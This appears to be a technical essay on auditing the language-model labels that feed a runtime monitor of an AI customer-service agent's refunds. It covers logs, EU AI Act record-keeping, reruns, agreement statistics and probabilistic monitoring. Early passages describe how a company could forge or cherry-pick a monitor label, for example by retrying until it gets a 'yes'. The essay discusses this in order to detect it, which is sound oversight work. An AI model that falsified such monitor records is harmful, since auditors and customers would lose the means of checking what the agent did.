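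An auditor therefore needs a record that the company doesn't write, such as the model provider's usage log. If the log shows 22 calls and the company's file has one, the auditor has caught the company leaving out calls. Matching totals prove less, since the company might have used a second account or another provider that hosts the same model. Labeling each message as it arrives and sending the hash out immediately would also help, because the company wouldn't yet know which refunds customers will dispute. The company could still cheat with a program that automatically retries until it gets a "yes".

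### Personal data in the prompts

A full prompt contains whatever the customer wrote, which may include a name, an address or the medical reason for a return. Keeping thousands of these prompts for a possible audit creates a privacy risk that the customers did not choose. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* leaves confidentiality out of its prototype and notes that companies logging sensitive data would need access controls and encryption.

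*aiAuthZ* describes a way to delete the text without breaking the chain. The hashes cover fingerprints of the content and the decisions, not the encrypted content itself. When the retention period ends, the software clears the content, marks the row as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. The remaining rows still verify. However, anyone who guesses a short message, such as the customer's "fine, whatever, just do it", can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the result. Mixing a secret random value into each message before hashing it prevents this, if the company deletes the value along with the text.

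Deletion limits the audit. The auditor can still run the monitor on the labels (no, yes, no) and get "satisfied", but can't rebuild the prompt, and nobody can read step 2 to decide whether the customer agreed. The replay in kpifinity's system also has to skip entries whose underlying data the company has already deleted. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the labels, versions and hashes for years, and the customers' words only for as long as a customer can dispute a refund.

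### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require some companies to keep logs, though it doesn't specifically require a record of labels. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems.

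Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. According to *Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use these systems.

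The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets the starting dates for all three articles. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. A system already on the market by then generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

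A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. A company whose agent is high-risk could comply with Article 12 and still be unable to support a recheck, because the article doesn't mention prompts, raw outputs or formula versions. Zhao complains more broadly that the article requires recording without naming the records that would settle a particular claim. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further and argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply when people and AI systems share the work. The recording duty also may not cover a labeler that an outside auditor runs afterward, since that labeler may not be part of the high-risk system. A company that deletes its logs after the six-month minimum will have nothing to recheck if a customer complains later.

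## The case for running the labeler again

An auditor can test a company's verdict even if every recorded label is lost, as long as the conversation and the labeler's prompt and model survive. The auditor runs the labeler on the messages again, then runs the monitor on the new labels. The auditor still has to trust that the trace is real, because a forged conversation can be labeled as easily as a real one. But unlike a recheck, a rerun doesn't rely on the labels the company recorded.

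Suppose an employee typed "yes" into the record for step 2 without ever calling the model, then made up a raw output, a time and token probabilities. The recheck would still succeed, because the hashes match, the parser reads "Yes" as yes and the monitor returns "satisfied". But if the labeler nearly always answers "no" to that message, running it twenty more times will make the entry look very odd, even if the auditor doesn't have the provider's usage log.

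Reruns can also expose a faulty parser. In a recheck, the company's parser reads the same stored outputs, so it repeats its mistakes. On a rerun, the model may word the same answer differently, and a parser that searches for the word "yes" may then return a different label. Parsing failures can be common. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had language models judge pairs of chatbot answers ten times each, and in one pilot the software couldn't extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses. Ayyagari then switched to an enforced answer format.

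A label can also be wrong without a bug or a lie. A model that returns "no" nineteen times in twenty may have returned "yes" on the one call the company made. Reruns will show how unusual that "yes" was.

### What the auditor has to fix in advance

To test the company's labeler, the auditor needs the same model version, rendered prompt, settings, answer format and parser. The service used to reach the model can also affect its answers. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) asked language models about companies' annual reports. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions as "high risk" through its developer's service, but answered all 20 when Spörer sent identical requests through another company's proxy.

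Each rerun should start a new session, so the model can't see its previous answers, and the prompt should leave out the verdict and the recorded label being tested. Some labelers include labels from earlier steps in the prompt, a design that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest. To test only the label at step 2, the auditor should then supply the recorded label for step 1, because a new one could change the prompt for step 2. To test the whole verdict, the auditor should label the trace from the beginning and pass each new label on to the next prompt.

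Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns for public rankings of chatbots, which average over hundreds of comparisons. Five is too few to judge a single refund, because even if all five reruns return "yes", the labeler's true rate of "yes" could be as low as 48% (the lower end of a 95% interval). Rerunning one label 20 times takes only 20 calls, but doing this for all 2,000 labels in a long trace would take 40,000, so an auditor might begin with the labels that could change the verdict.

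The auditor also needs a decision rule before making the first call. One possible rule for twenty reruns, with unreadable answers counted as mismatches, is:

- If 18 or more match the record, the recorded label stands.
- If 3 to 17 match, a person reads the message.
- If 2 or fewer match, a person reads the message and the company has to explain the record.

The thresholds are arbitrary, but their effects are easy to calculate. A recorded label would get at least 18 matches in 92% of audits if the model gives that label 95% of the time, but in fewer than 4% if the model gives it 70% of the time.

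Without a rule, the company would say that 14 out of 20 is enough because it is a majority, and the customer would point to the other six. An auditor paid by the company could also stop rerunning the labeler as soon as "yes" was ahead. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera advise researchers to specify their margins, voting rule and tie-breaking rule in advance. The prompt needs to be set in advance too. *Language Model Hacking*, a researcher's blog post, discusses two papers on labeling with language models, and both found considerable room to get a desired result by manipulating such choices.

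### Keeping later steps out of the prompt

When the labeler first labeled step 2, its prompt contained only steps 1 and 2. The auditor has the whole log and may find it easier to paste everything into the prompt. The model may then infer from the refund, issued two steps later, that the customer agreed to it. That makes the audit circular, because the rule requires consent before the refund and the model is using the refund as evidence of consent. The labeler would be most likely to miss refunds issued without consent, which are the violations the rule is meant to catch.

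Later steps can also change a label from "yes" to "no". Suppose the message at step 3 is "wait, what fee?" Anyone who reads it will doubt, perhaps rightly, that the customer accepted a fee at step 2. But an auditor who includes step 3 is judging what the customer turned out to mean, whereas the original labeler had to judge whether step 2, read after step 1, accepted the fee. A "no" reached with hindsight may help settle the customer's complaint, but it doesn't show that the company's labeler would have answered "no" at the time.

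The definition by Alamdari and colleagues avoids this problem because their labeler takes the trace only up to the current step. But a company may have labeled complete logs, with every later step visible. A faithful rerun then has to give the model the same complete logs, and the auditor should note in the report that the labels used hindsight.

Too little context also changes the question. One of Ayyagari's tests used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, but showed the judge each turn separately, so the judge had to grade responses to requests such as "revise your previous answer" without seeing the previous answer. A labeler that sees only "fine, whatever, just do it" likewise can't tell what "it" is.

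### Fourteen out of twenty, and none out of twenty

Suppose the auditor reruns the labeler on step 2 of the refund example, where the company recorded "yes", and gets "yes" in 14 of 20 runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for the labeler's rate of "yes" is 46% to 88%. For every rate in this interval, the chance of getting 14 or more "yes" answers is at least 2.5%, and so is the chance of getting 14 or fewer. This assumes that the runs are independent and the rate stays the same.

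This result makes the recorded "yes" look ordinary, so the auditor has no particular reason to suspect a forgery or a parser fault. The auditor can't rule them out, though, because an invented "yes" would look the same. So would a "yes" that the company got by running the labeler twice. Since the interval includes 50%, the auditor can't be confident that "yes" is the labeler's usual answer. The result also doesn't show whether the customer agreed. Because steps 1 and 3 were labeled "no", each of the six reruns that returned "no" would have led to "violated".

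Suppose another conversation also has a recorded "yes", but 20 reruns all return "no". The interval for the labeler's "yes" rate on that conversation is then 0% to 17%. This doesn't prove that anyone invented the label, because a labeler that answers "yes" 10% of the time will return "no" in all 20 reruns 12% of the time.

Comparing the record directly with the reruns is more informative. If the same process produced all 21 answers, the single "yes" was equally likely to fall on any of the 21 calls, so the chance that it fell on the company's call is 1 in 21, or about 5%. That is suspicious if the auditor had already picked out the label, but much less so if the label was found in a large search. If each call had about a 5% chance of giving the less common answer, an auditor who reran each of the 2,000 labels in a long trace 20 times would, by luck alone, find around 36 records that disagreed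 with all 20 of their reruns.

The mismatch has innocent explanations too. The provider may have changed the model, or the auditor may have rebuilt the prompt incorrectly. To investigate, the auditor can rerun a random sample of undisputed labels from the same week. If many of those also don't match, the auditor is probably not running the labeler that the company used. If nearly all of them match, something is probably wrong with this record, and the company should explain it.

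### Asking a different model

A relabel tests whether a different model agrees with the recorded label, whereas a rerun tests how often the company's model would repeat it. If the different model outputs "no" at step 2, the auditor still can't tell whether the recorded "yes" was a fluke. However, a different model may catch an error that the company's model makes every time. Sometimes an auditor has to relabel because, as Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) point out in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, "the annotator itself can be retired."

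Spörer reports a successful relabel. Claude Opus 4.6 graded sixteen models' answers against reference answers, and the later Claude Opus 4.8 graded four more models. Spörer then had independent judges regrade a sample of 100 items, including one open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Raw agreement was 89% to 94%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.88, and Spörer concludes that the grades do not depend on the version of the judge.

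Kappa corrects raw agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two labelers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labeler uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Spörer's figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, since (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88.

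Chance agreement would be much higher for "accepted", because most messages in a conversation don't accept anything. If two labelers each answer "yes" to 5% of messages, they will agree by chance on 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, of them. Raw agreement of 94% would then give a kappa of only 0.37. An audit report that gave only the 94% would hide how weak the agreement is.

A sample of 100 also leaves some uncertainty, since the 95% interval for 89 agreements runs from 81% to 94%. Spörer's judges had a fairly well-defined task, with a reference answer to compare against and instructions such as requiring at least 60% of the listed financial metrics.

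Agreement can be far lower when the question is vaguer. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* compares three frontier models that used the same rubric to score how exposed the same work tasks are to AI. Agreement was as low as 57%, and the highest average score was 3.6 times the lowest. Deciding whether "fine, whatever, just do it" accepts a fee is probably more like scoring exposure than like checking a revenue figure.

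Even strong agreement between labelers may come from shared mistakes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had language models label tweets by US legislators as civil or uncivil, then compared the results with human labels. The five best setups all mislabeled the same 298 tweets, 10.3% of the total. If one of the five had produced the original labels, an auditor who relabeled those tweets with another would have gotten the same wrong labels.

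### The replication debate in political science

Political scientists have argued about reruns because many of them now use language models to label speeches, tweets and advertisements for statistical analysis. Christopher Barrie, Alexis Palmer and Arthur Spirling criticize this practice in *Replication for Language Models*. Barrie (2025) summarized their first finding in a social media post, writing that the field's current uses of language models don't meet basic standards of reproducibility.

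According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, who discuss the paper, Barrie and his coauthors ask whether other researchers can repeat a result exactly and whether the result depends on one particular tool. Researchers can repeat the results of traditional statistical code exactly, but only on a suitable computer setup. They can't exactly repeat labels from crowds of online workers, since nobody can recruit the same workers again, but different crowds produce similar averages. Barrie and his coauthors argue that proprietary language models fail both tests, because the output varies and the company that runs the model can change or withdraw it.

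The researchers tested this by running the same labeling tasks on the same model over several months. They also repeated one task many times and averaged the output. In both tests, the labels varied enough to affect the estimates and statistical significance of later analyses. The language models varied more from run to run than the human coders did, except for an open-weight Llama model on the researchers' own machine, which varied less.

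Timoneda and Vallejo Vera agree with most of this but think the Llama result changes the conclusion. If an open-weight model is more consistent than people, the problem may be with proprietary services more than with language models in general. They also object that the comparison used several models but only one pool of crowd workers. Several pools, or research assistants trained by different people, might have varied as much as the models did.

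Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report three runs of Gemma 4, an open-weight model, on political advertisements as evidence that results can replicate. Its F1 scores, which combine two measures of accuracy, were 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. They acknowledge that individual labels can still change even when the scores are this steady.

A company choosing a labeler has reason to prefer an open-weight model, because it can save the exact version and give it to an auditor. Both sides of the debate recommend this for research, and McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, give similar advice to psychologists. But a labeler that is easy to rerun might be worse at recognizing grudging consent. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *No Big Deal*, describe a tension between replication norms and the use of state-of-the-art models.

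### Which label should stand

The main objection to rerunning is that a disagreement doesn't show which label is right. If the company recorded "yes" and most reruns return "no", the auditor has learned how the labeler usually answers, but that answer may be wrong, as it was for the customer who grudgingly accepted the fee.

The objection is a good reason not to let reruns overwrite the record, but an auditor can still use reruns to choose which messages a person should read. Spörer used disagreements this way when checking new reference answers. Two people independently answered 46 questions, and their disagreements were resolved by checking the relevant pages of the annual report. Spörer also had some of the models answer every question and reviewed each answer that the judge marked wrong. This led to corrections in 82 of the existing human-written reference answers, of which 67 were incomplete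 and 15 contained claims that the source text didn't support.

This method can't find an error that the model and the reference answer share. Similarly, an auditor who reads only the disputed messages will miss any error that appears in both the record and every rerun, and so should also read a random sample of messages on which every rerun matched the record.

The right label depends on the audit's purpose. An auditor who has to explain why the system allowed the refund needs the recorded "yes", so it always stays in the file.

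Suppose the model recorded "yes" when asked whether the customer accepted the fee, but answered "no" in all 20 reruns. The recorded "yes" is too weak to support a verdict of "satisfied". The auditor should withdraw that verdict, but shouldn't declare a violation just because the same model kept answering "no". Someone has to read the conversation first, and the report should give that person's label and reasons alongside the original label.

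## The case for reporting a probability of violation

An auditor who withdraws a verdict of "satisfied" without declaring a violation still has to tell the company and the customer something. The auditor could report a probability, such as a 19% chance that the agent broke the rule.

The main argument for reporting a probability is that a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how uncertain its labels were. Suppose one customer writes "Yes, I accept the fee" and another writes "fine, whatever, just do it". If the labeler answers "yes" to both, the monitor returns "satisfied" for both refunds, and anyone who reads only the verdicts will think the two refunds are equally safe.

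Reducing uncertain labels to yes or no can also make the verdict wrong. Suppose a customer sends five vague messages before a refund, each with a 40% chance of accepting the fee. The best yes-or-no label for each message is "no", so the monitor returns "violated". But if the messages are independent, the chance that none of them accepted the fee is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the verdict is about 92% likely to be wrong.

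Long conversations cause the opposite problem, because one false "yes" before the refund is enough for a verdict of "satisfied". A labeler that wrongly labels 10% of messages without an acceptance "yes" has an 88% chance of at least one false "yes" in 20 such messages.

Probabilities are also easy to add up. If 1,000 refunds each have a 19% chance of having broken the rule, the company should expect about 190 violations, even if the monitor returned "satisfied" every time. That estimate, which the verdicts alone would not provide, would help the company decide whether to fix its agent.

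### Replacing the current state with a distribution

An ordinary monitor is in exactly one state after each step. To keep track of doubt, the software can instead store a probability for every state and update these probabilities as it reads the trace:

bₜ(q′) = Σ_q Σ_x bₜ₋₁(q) · Pₜ(x) · [δ(q, x) = q′]

Here bₜ(q) is the probability that the monitor is in state q after step t, Pₜ(x) is the probability that step t has the set of labels x, and δ is the rule that gives the monitor's next state. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it isn't. For each combination of a state the monitor could be in and a set of labels the step could have, the software looks up the next state and adds the combination's probability to that state's total.

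*DeepDFA* (2024), which describes a way to learn automata with neural networks, writes this update as a matrix multiplication. *NeSyA* (2024) uses a similar update with label probabilities from a neural network, and compares it to the update for a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a process whose states nobody can observe directly.

For the refund monitor, all the probability starts in "not yet accepted". Each customer message that has probability p of being labeled "accepted" moves a fraction p of the probability still in "not yet accepted" to "accepted". The refund call then moves what remains in "not yet accepted" to "violated".

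Suppose that many reruns have shown that the labeler answers "yes" to the three customer messages at rates of 0.05, 0.70 and 0.05.

| Step | Chance of the label "accepted" | Not yet accepted | Accepted | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.285 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.271 | 0.729 | 0 |
| 4 (refund call) | 0 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.271 |

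A fresh run reports a violation only when all three messages get the label "no", which has probability 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.95, or 27%. Multiplying the rates is correct if each message gets its own session and the prompts leave out earlier labels.

The table would also be useful while the agent is still working. After step 3, there is a 27% chance that the monitor is still waiting for an acceptance. The system could hold the refund and have the agent ask about the fee again, which would settle the matter more reliably than calculating a probability.

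### The chance that the agent broke the rule

The 27% is the chance that a fresh run of the labeler would contradict the company's verdict of "satisfied", so it describes the labeler's behavior rather than the customer's. If the labeler always mistook "just do it" for consent, the algorithm would report a 0% chance of violation even for a refund that broke the rule.

To estimate whether the agent broke the rule, the auditor has to run the same algorithm on different inputs. Each message needs the probability that it really accepted the fee, given its recorded label. Calculating this takes three numbers:

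- the labeler's sensitivity, which is the share of real acceptances that it labels "yes";
- its false-positive rate, which is the share of all other messages that it labels "yes";
- the prior, which is the chance that a message accepts the fee before anyone looks at its label.

Suppose these are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a message labeled "yes" really accepted the fee is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 = 0.794

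and for a message labeled "no" it is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.03 / 0.66 = 0.045

These results are called posteriors. For the recorded labels no, yes and no, they are 0.045, 0.794 and 0.045. If the steps are independent, the chance that no message accepted the fee is 0.955 × 0.206 × 0.955, or about 19%.

The result depends heavily on the prior. A prior of 0.05 may be more realistic, since acceptances are rare, and it raises the chance of a violation to 67%. A prior of 0.5 lowers it to 8%. Two auditors could therefore report very different probabilities from the same records without either making an arithmetic error.

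A probability calculated this way still depends on how the labeler happens to answer in a single call. If it had answered "no" at step 2, all three labels would be "no", and the chance of a violation would be 87% instead of 19%. Anyone can recheck the 19% from the recorded labels and the three numbers, but rerunning the labeler could produce a very different figure.

A steadier method would use the labeler's rate of "yes" answers over repeated runs instead of a single answer. The auditor could take messages that people have already labeled, pick out those to which the labeler answers "yes" about 70% of the time, and use the share that really accepted a fee as the input for step 2. Rerunning the labeler might move the rate from 70% to 65%, but rarely to zero.

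### Bounds without independence

The 19% assumes that the messages are independent, so that whether the customer accepted the fee in one message has no bearing on the others. Without this assumption, the three posteriors still limit the answer. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ stand for an acceptance in each message. The agent broke the rule if none of these happened, which has probability

1 − Pr(A₁ or A₂ or A₃)

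The chance of at least one acceptance can't be smaller than the chance of the most likely one, which is 0.794 for message 2. The chance of a violation is therefore at most 1 − 0.794, or 0.206. It would be that high if the customer never accepted in message 1 or 3 without also accepting in message 2.

The chance of at least one acceptance also can't exceed the sum of the three posteriors, which is 0.885 before rounding, so the chance of a violation is at least 0.115. It would be exactly 0.115 if the customer never accepted more than once.

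The range from 0.115 to 0.206 is narrow because only one of the three messages is in serious doubt. For the five vague messages with a 40% chance each, the same reasoning gives a range from 0% to 60%.

Even the narrow range holds only if the three posteriors are correct given the whole conversation, but each was calculated from a single label. When messages are related, the labels at steps 1 and 3 are also evidence about step 2. Suppose a customer accepts at most once, with a 30% chance for each message, which leaves a 10% chance of no acceptance. The probability that the customer never accepts and the labels are no, yes and no is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.0081. The probability that the customer accepts exactly once and the labels are the same is 0.2241. The chance of a violation is then 0.0081 / 0.2322, or 3.5%, far below the lower bound.

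Much of that drop comes from the starting assumptions. When the messages were independent, the chance that none of them accepted the fee was 0.7³, or 34%, before the auditor saw any labels. An auditor therefore needs to state both how likely each message is to accept the fee and how the messages are related.

### From a classifier's errors to a formula

Engineers have calculated similar probabilities for self-driving cars, which can misclassify pedestrians. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) starts from a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true class, the share of cases the classifier puts in each class. A confusion matrix for "accepted" would have two classes, so the sensitivity and false-positive rate would be enough to fill it in.

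In their example, a simulated car approaches a section of sidewalk that contains a pedestrian, another object or nothing. The car must stop there for a pedestrian and must not stop otherwise. In one of their matrices, the classifier recognizes 10 of 15 pedestrians, labels 2 as objects and reports an empty sidewalk for the other 3. At every step the car receives a classification, and its controller adjusts its speed accordingly.

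Badithela and colleagues get the probability of each move by adding the matrix entries for all the classifications that would lead to it. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one and chance. A program called Storm then computes the probability that the chain satisfies the formula.

With a pedestrian present, a car with a higher top speed was generally less likely to stop correctly, because a fast car has fewer chances to recover from a mistake. Making the classifier more sensitive to pedestrians, which also produced more false alarms, made the car more likely to stop whether or not a pedestrian was there. A labeler tuned to catch every acceptance could similarly mark consent in messages that don't contain any.

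Badithela and colleagues fix the true state and ask what the system will do. Applied to the refund, their approach would give a probability of 0.9³, or 73%, that the monitor reports a violation if the customer never accepted the fee. If the customer accepted only at step 2, the monitor would wrongly report a violation with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 8%. These figures describe how well the audit works, but an auditor with a recorded verdict needs to reason from the labels back to the truth. This again requires a prior, and Badithela and colleagues note that they could compute an overall probability if they knew how likely each true state was.

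A wrong classification also changes what the car does, so it can cause a violation. In an audit after the fact, a wrong label affects only what the auditor believes about a refund the shop has already paid.

### Estimating the state when events are missing

Monitoring slows a program down, so some tools skip events to save time. The monitor then evaluates the remaining events and gives no warning that the missing ones might have changed the result. To deal with these gaps, Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, keep a probability distribution over the states the monitor could be in. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) describes this as one of the oldest papers in runtime verification on logs that show only part of what happened.

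Stoller and colleagues first learn a hidden Markov model of the program from complete logs. When exactly one event is missing, the model fills in what might have happened:

αₜ₊₁(j, n) = Σᵢ Σₘ αₜ(i, m) · Aᵢⱼ · pⱼ(m, n)

αₜ(i, m) is the joint probability of the events observed so far, the program being in hidden state i and the monitor being in state m. Aᵢⱼ is the chance that the program moves from i to j, and pⱼ(m, n) is the chance that an event in state j takes the monitor from m to n. At the end of the log, the share of the total in the monitor's accepting states is the probability that the run satisfied the rule.

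Stoller and colleagues tested the method on 200 logs from a simulated Mars rover, each containing 200 commands. The rule was that every command must eventually succeed without failing first, and about half the logs violated it. They trained the model on half the logs, then replaced 47% of the events with gaps. They grouped the test results by predicted probability and compared each group's average prediction with the share that had satisfied the rule. The average difference was 0.0205, against 0.3135 for a monitor that ignored the gaps.

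That is very accurate for logs with almost half their events missing. But the same simulator produced the training and test logs, and a model of real customers would probably fit less well. The researchers also used the original logs to match each gap to the right command, which they admit a real monitor couldn't do perfectly.

An auditor could use the same kind of test on refunds. Among conversations with a predicted 19% chance of violation, careful readers should find that about one in five broke the rule. If they find that half did, the prior or the error rates assumed for the labeler must be wrong.

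The published method doesn't cover wrong labels, because it assumes that the log determines the monitor's state exactly when no events are missing. An auditor could adapt it by treating the real acceptance as hidden and the recorded label as an observation that is sometimes wrong. The transition probabilities could then express how messages are related, for example that customers seldom accept the same fee twice. According to *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013), the algorithm takes a lot of computing for long sequences of gaps, which is a problem for live monitoring. This should matter little for a closed log and a monitor with three states.

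### Searching videos with temporal formulas

Video search is a closer match, because the uncertainty comes from labels that a model produced. In *Specification-Driven Video Search via Foundation Models and Formal Verification*, Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2023) search for videos that satisfy rules such as "never show faces". GPT-4 turns the rule into a formula, and an object detector then gives a confidence score for each proposition in each frame.

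The score is not a probability, so the researchers calibrate it. They ran the detector on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, and measured how often its detections were correct at each level of confidence. They fitted this curve to the results:

M(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−50 · (c − 0.56)))

According to the curve, a detection with a confidence of 0.50 is correct 5% of the time, while one with a confidence of 0.60 is correct 88% of the time. The raw scores would therefore have been poor estimates of the probability that either detection was correct.

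Yang and colleagues multiply the calibrated probabilities of the propositions within each frame, and then across frames, to get the probability of each label sequence. A model checker adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that satisfy the formula. Only one sequence satisfies "never show faces", the one with no face in any frame. The refund example has the same structure, since a violation requires three "no" labels. One college's introductory video had a 0.7% chance of satisfying the rule, so the search left it out.

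The search keeps every video with a probability above 50%. About 90% of its selections were correct on a set of privacy-sensitive clips, and about 95% were correct on groups of ten images from a driving dataset. In both tests, it found over 80% of what it should have. Yang and colleagues say their method provides "probabilistic guarantees", but this depends on their assumption that the detector is as accurate on new videos as it was on ImageNet.

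Choi, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding*, use a similar method to find scenes in long videos. They report F1 scores 9% to 15% higher than when GPT-4 does the temporal reasoning over the same kind of frame labels. GPT-4's performance dropped sharply on videos longer than about 1,000 seconds (17 minutes), while their method continued to perform well on videos up to 40 minutes long.

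Their results also depend heavily on the labeler. On driving videos from Waymo, the F1 score for "A until B" was 0.83 with the best detector tested and 0.20 with the worst, using the same logic. The detectors see one frame at a time, so they can recognize a man on a horse but struggle with a man falling from one.

Video researchers continue to use this approach. *RT-NeuS* (2026) computes the probability that a video satisfies a formula and picks out a matching segment. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, then uses that segment to answer a question about the video. *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification* (2024) asks a vision-language model whether a proposition such as "person in the car" holds, and uses the probability of "Yes" or "No" as the model's confidence.

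A labeler for agent traces could supply the same kind of number. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.61 and its sampling settings don't change that probability, it should answer "yes" in about 61% of reruns. Reading the probability once could replace many repeated calls when the auditor only wants to know how likely a rerun is to give a different verdict. To estimate the probability that the customer accepted the fee, the auditor would still have to calibrate the score, as Yang and colleagues did.

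### Language models as labelers

Nobody seems to have published a method in 2025 or 2026 that reports a probability of violation for agent traces labeled by a language model, although one may exist. Alamdari and colleagues report how accurately their language models label individual propositions, but their guarantee still assumes the labels are correct.

The closest related work uses reward machines. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) describes these as automata that reward a learning agent according to the sequence of events, using labels much as a monitor does. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that when labels contain errors, nobody can know the automaton's current state, only how likely each state is.

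*RM-VLM* (2026) applies this idea to labels from vision-language models. According to the paper, treating such labels as certain can significantly harm the agent's performance, so the method keeps a distribution over states and updates it using each proposition's true-positive and false-positive rates. It also uses a prior that depends on the automaton's state and rules out impossible combinations of labels. Such a prior could help with refunds, since a customer is more likely to accept a fee just after the agent has mentioned it.

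The main thing missing is calibration data. The algorithm would work the same way on customer messages as on images, but someone has to measure how often a particular model with a particular prompt mislabels impatience as consent.

### Monitors for systems that behave randomly

Some monitors report a confidence for a different reason. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) deals with rules like the one about paying invoices, for which the three-valued verdict stays "not yet decided" forever. Such rules make up 43 of the 97 formulas in a collection the paper cites.

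Fischer's monitor models the system as a Markov chain with unknown probabilities. It finds the chain that was most likely to produce the trace so far and uses it to predict whether the trace will eventually satisfy the rule. It calculates its confidence by comparing that chain with the most likely chain that would give the opposite prediction. Fischer proves that the prediction eventually becomes correct and that the confidence then grows without limit.

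The only uncertainty here is about the future, because Fischer defines each proposition as a set of states and the monitor can always determine which propositions hold. In the refund example, nothing about the future is in doubt by step 4, and a high confidence from such a monitor would not show whether "fine, whatever, just do it" accepted the fee. ProbGuard, a system described by Dantas and colleagues, bounds the probability that a language-model agent reaches an unsafe state. That probability also concerns what the agent will do, not what a message meant.

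### Too few examples to calibrate on

The most practical objection to reporting a probability is that the auditor may not have enough data. Suppose people have labeled 100 messages, and the labeler answered "yes" to 27 of the 30 that accepted a fee and to 7 of the 70 that didn't. This gives the sensitivity of 0.9 and false-positive rate of 0.1 used above, but the 95% confidence intervals run from 73% to 98% for the sensitivity and from 4% to 20% for the false-positive rate. Within these intervals, the chance that the agent broke the refund rule could be from 9% to 31%, even with the prior fixed at 0.3.

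If only 5% of messages accept a fee, an auditor would have to read about 600 randomly chosen messages to find 30 acceptances. The auditor would have to repeat this for every proposition, and possibly again whenever the company changed the model or prompt.

An auditor could use error rates from another shop or a public dataset, much as Yang and colleagues relied on ImageNet. But a labeler that works well on polite, carefully written messages may do much worse on angry ones, which are probably more common in disputes.

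Reporting a range is more honest than reporting 19%. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses hidden Markov models with lower and upper bounds instead of exact starting and transition probabilities. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that earlier methods based on state estimation don't give a conservative estimate of risk. A careful auditor might therefore report the full range of 9% to 31% for the company's refund and say how many hand-labeled messages it came from.

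### Errors that repeat

The calculations above also assume that the labeler's mistakes are independent, which is often unrealistic. If the labeler takes one customer's sarcasm for consent, it will probably do so again when the same customer is sarcastic two messages later. Badithela and colleagues similarly assume that the car classifies the same pedestrian independently at every step, although a pedestrian who is hard to see at one step will probably be hard to see at the next.

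Assuming independence can produce absurd results in long traces. At one frame per second, a five-minute video has 300 frames. If each frame independently had a 1% chance of containing a face, there would be only a 5% chance that the video never shows one. But neighboring frames are nearly identical, so they don't provide 300 separate chances for a face to appear.

Reruns of the same message are an even clearer case. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, each "yes" multiplies the odds of an acceptance by 9 and each "no" divides them by 9. If the auditor treated 14 "yes" answers and 6 "no" answers as independent evidence, the odds would rise by a factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million, which is far too much certainty to draw from one model reading the same five words 20 times.

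Bounds avoid the independence assumption, but they can be too wide to be useful, as they were for the five vague messages. A model of how the errors are related would give a narrower answer, but fitting one takes more hand-labeled conversations than most auditors have.

### Choosing a threshold

Critics can fairly say that reporting a probability only delays the yes-or-no answer, because somebody eventually has to decide whether to reverse a refund or accuse the company of breaking its rules. Reinforcement learning can avoid this decision. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) averages the agent's reward over the possible states, so the agent can receive a fraction of it. An auditor who finds a 19% probability of violation still has to decide whether to declare one.

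A yes-or-no verdict also depends on a cutoff, but it is harder to see. The model and its prompt determine how probable a violation must be before the labeler flags it, and nobody has to justify that cutoff. If the labeler reports a probability instead, the company has to choose the cutoff openly and can use different ones for different decisions.

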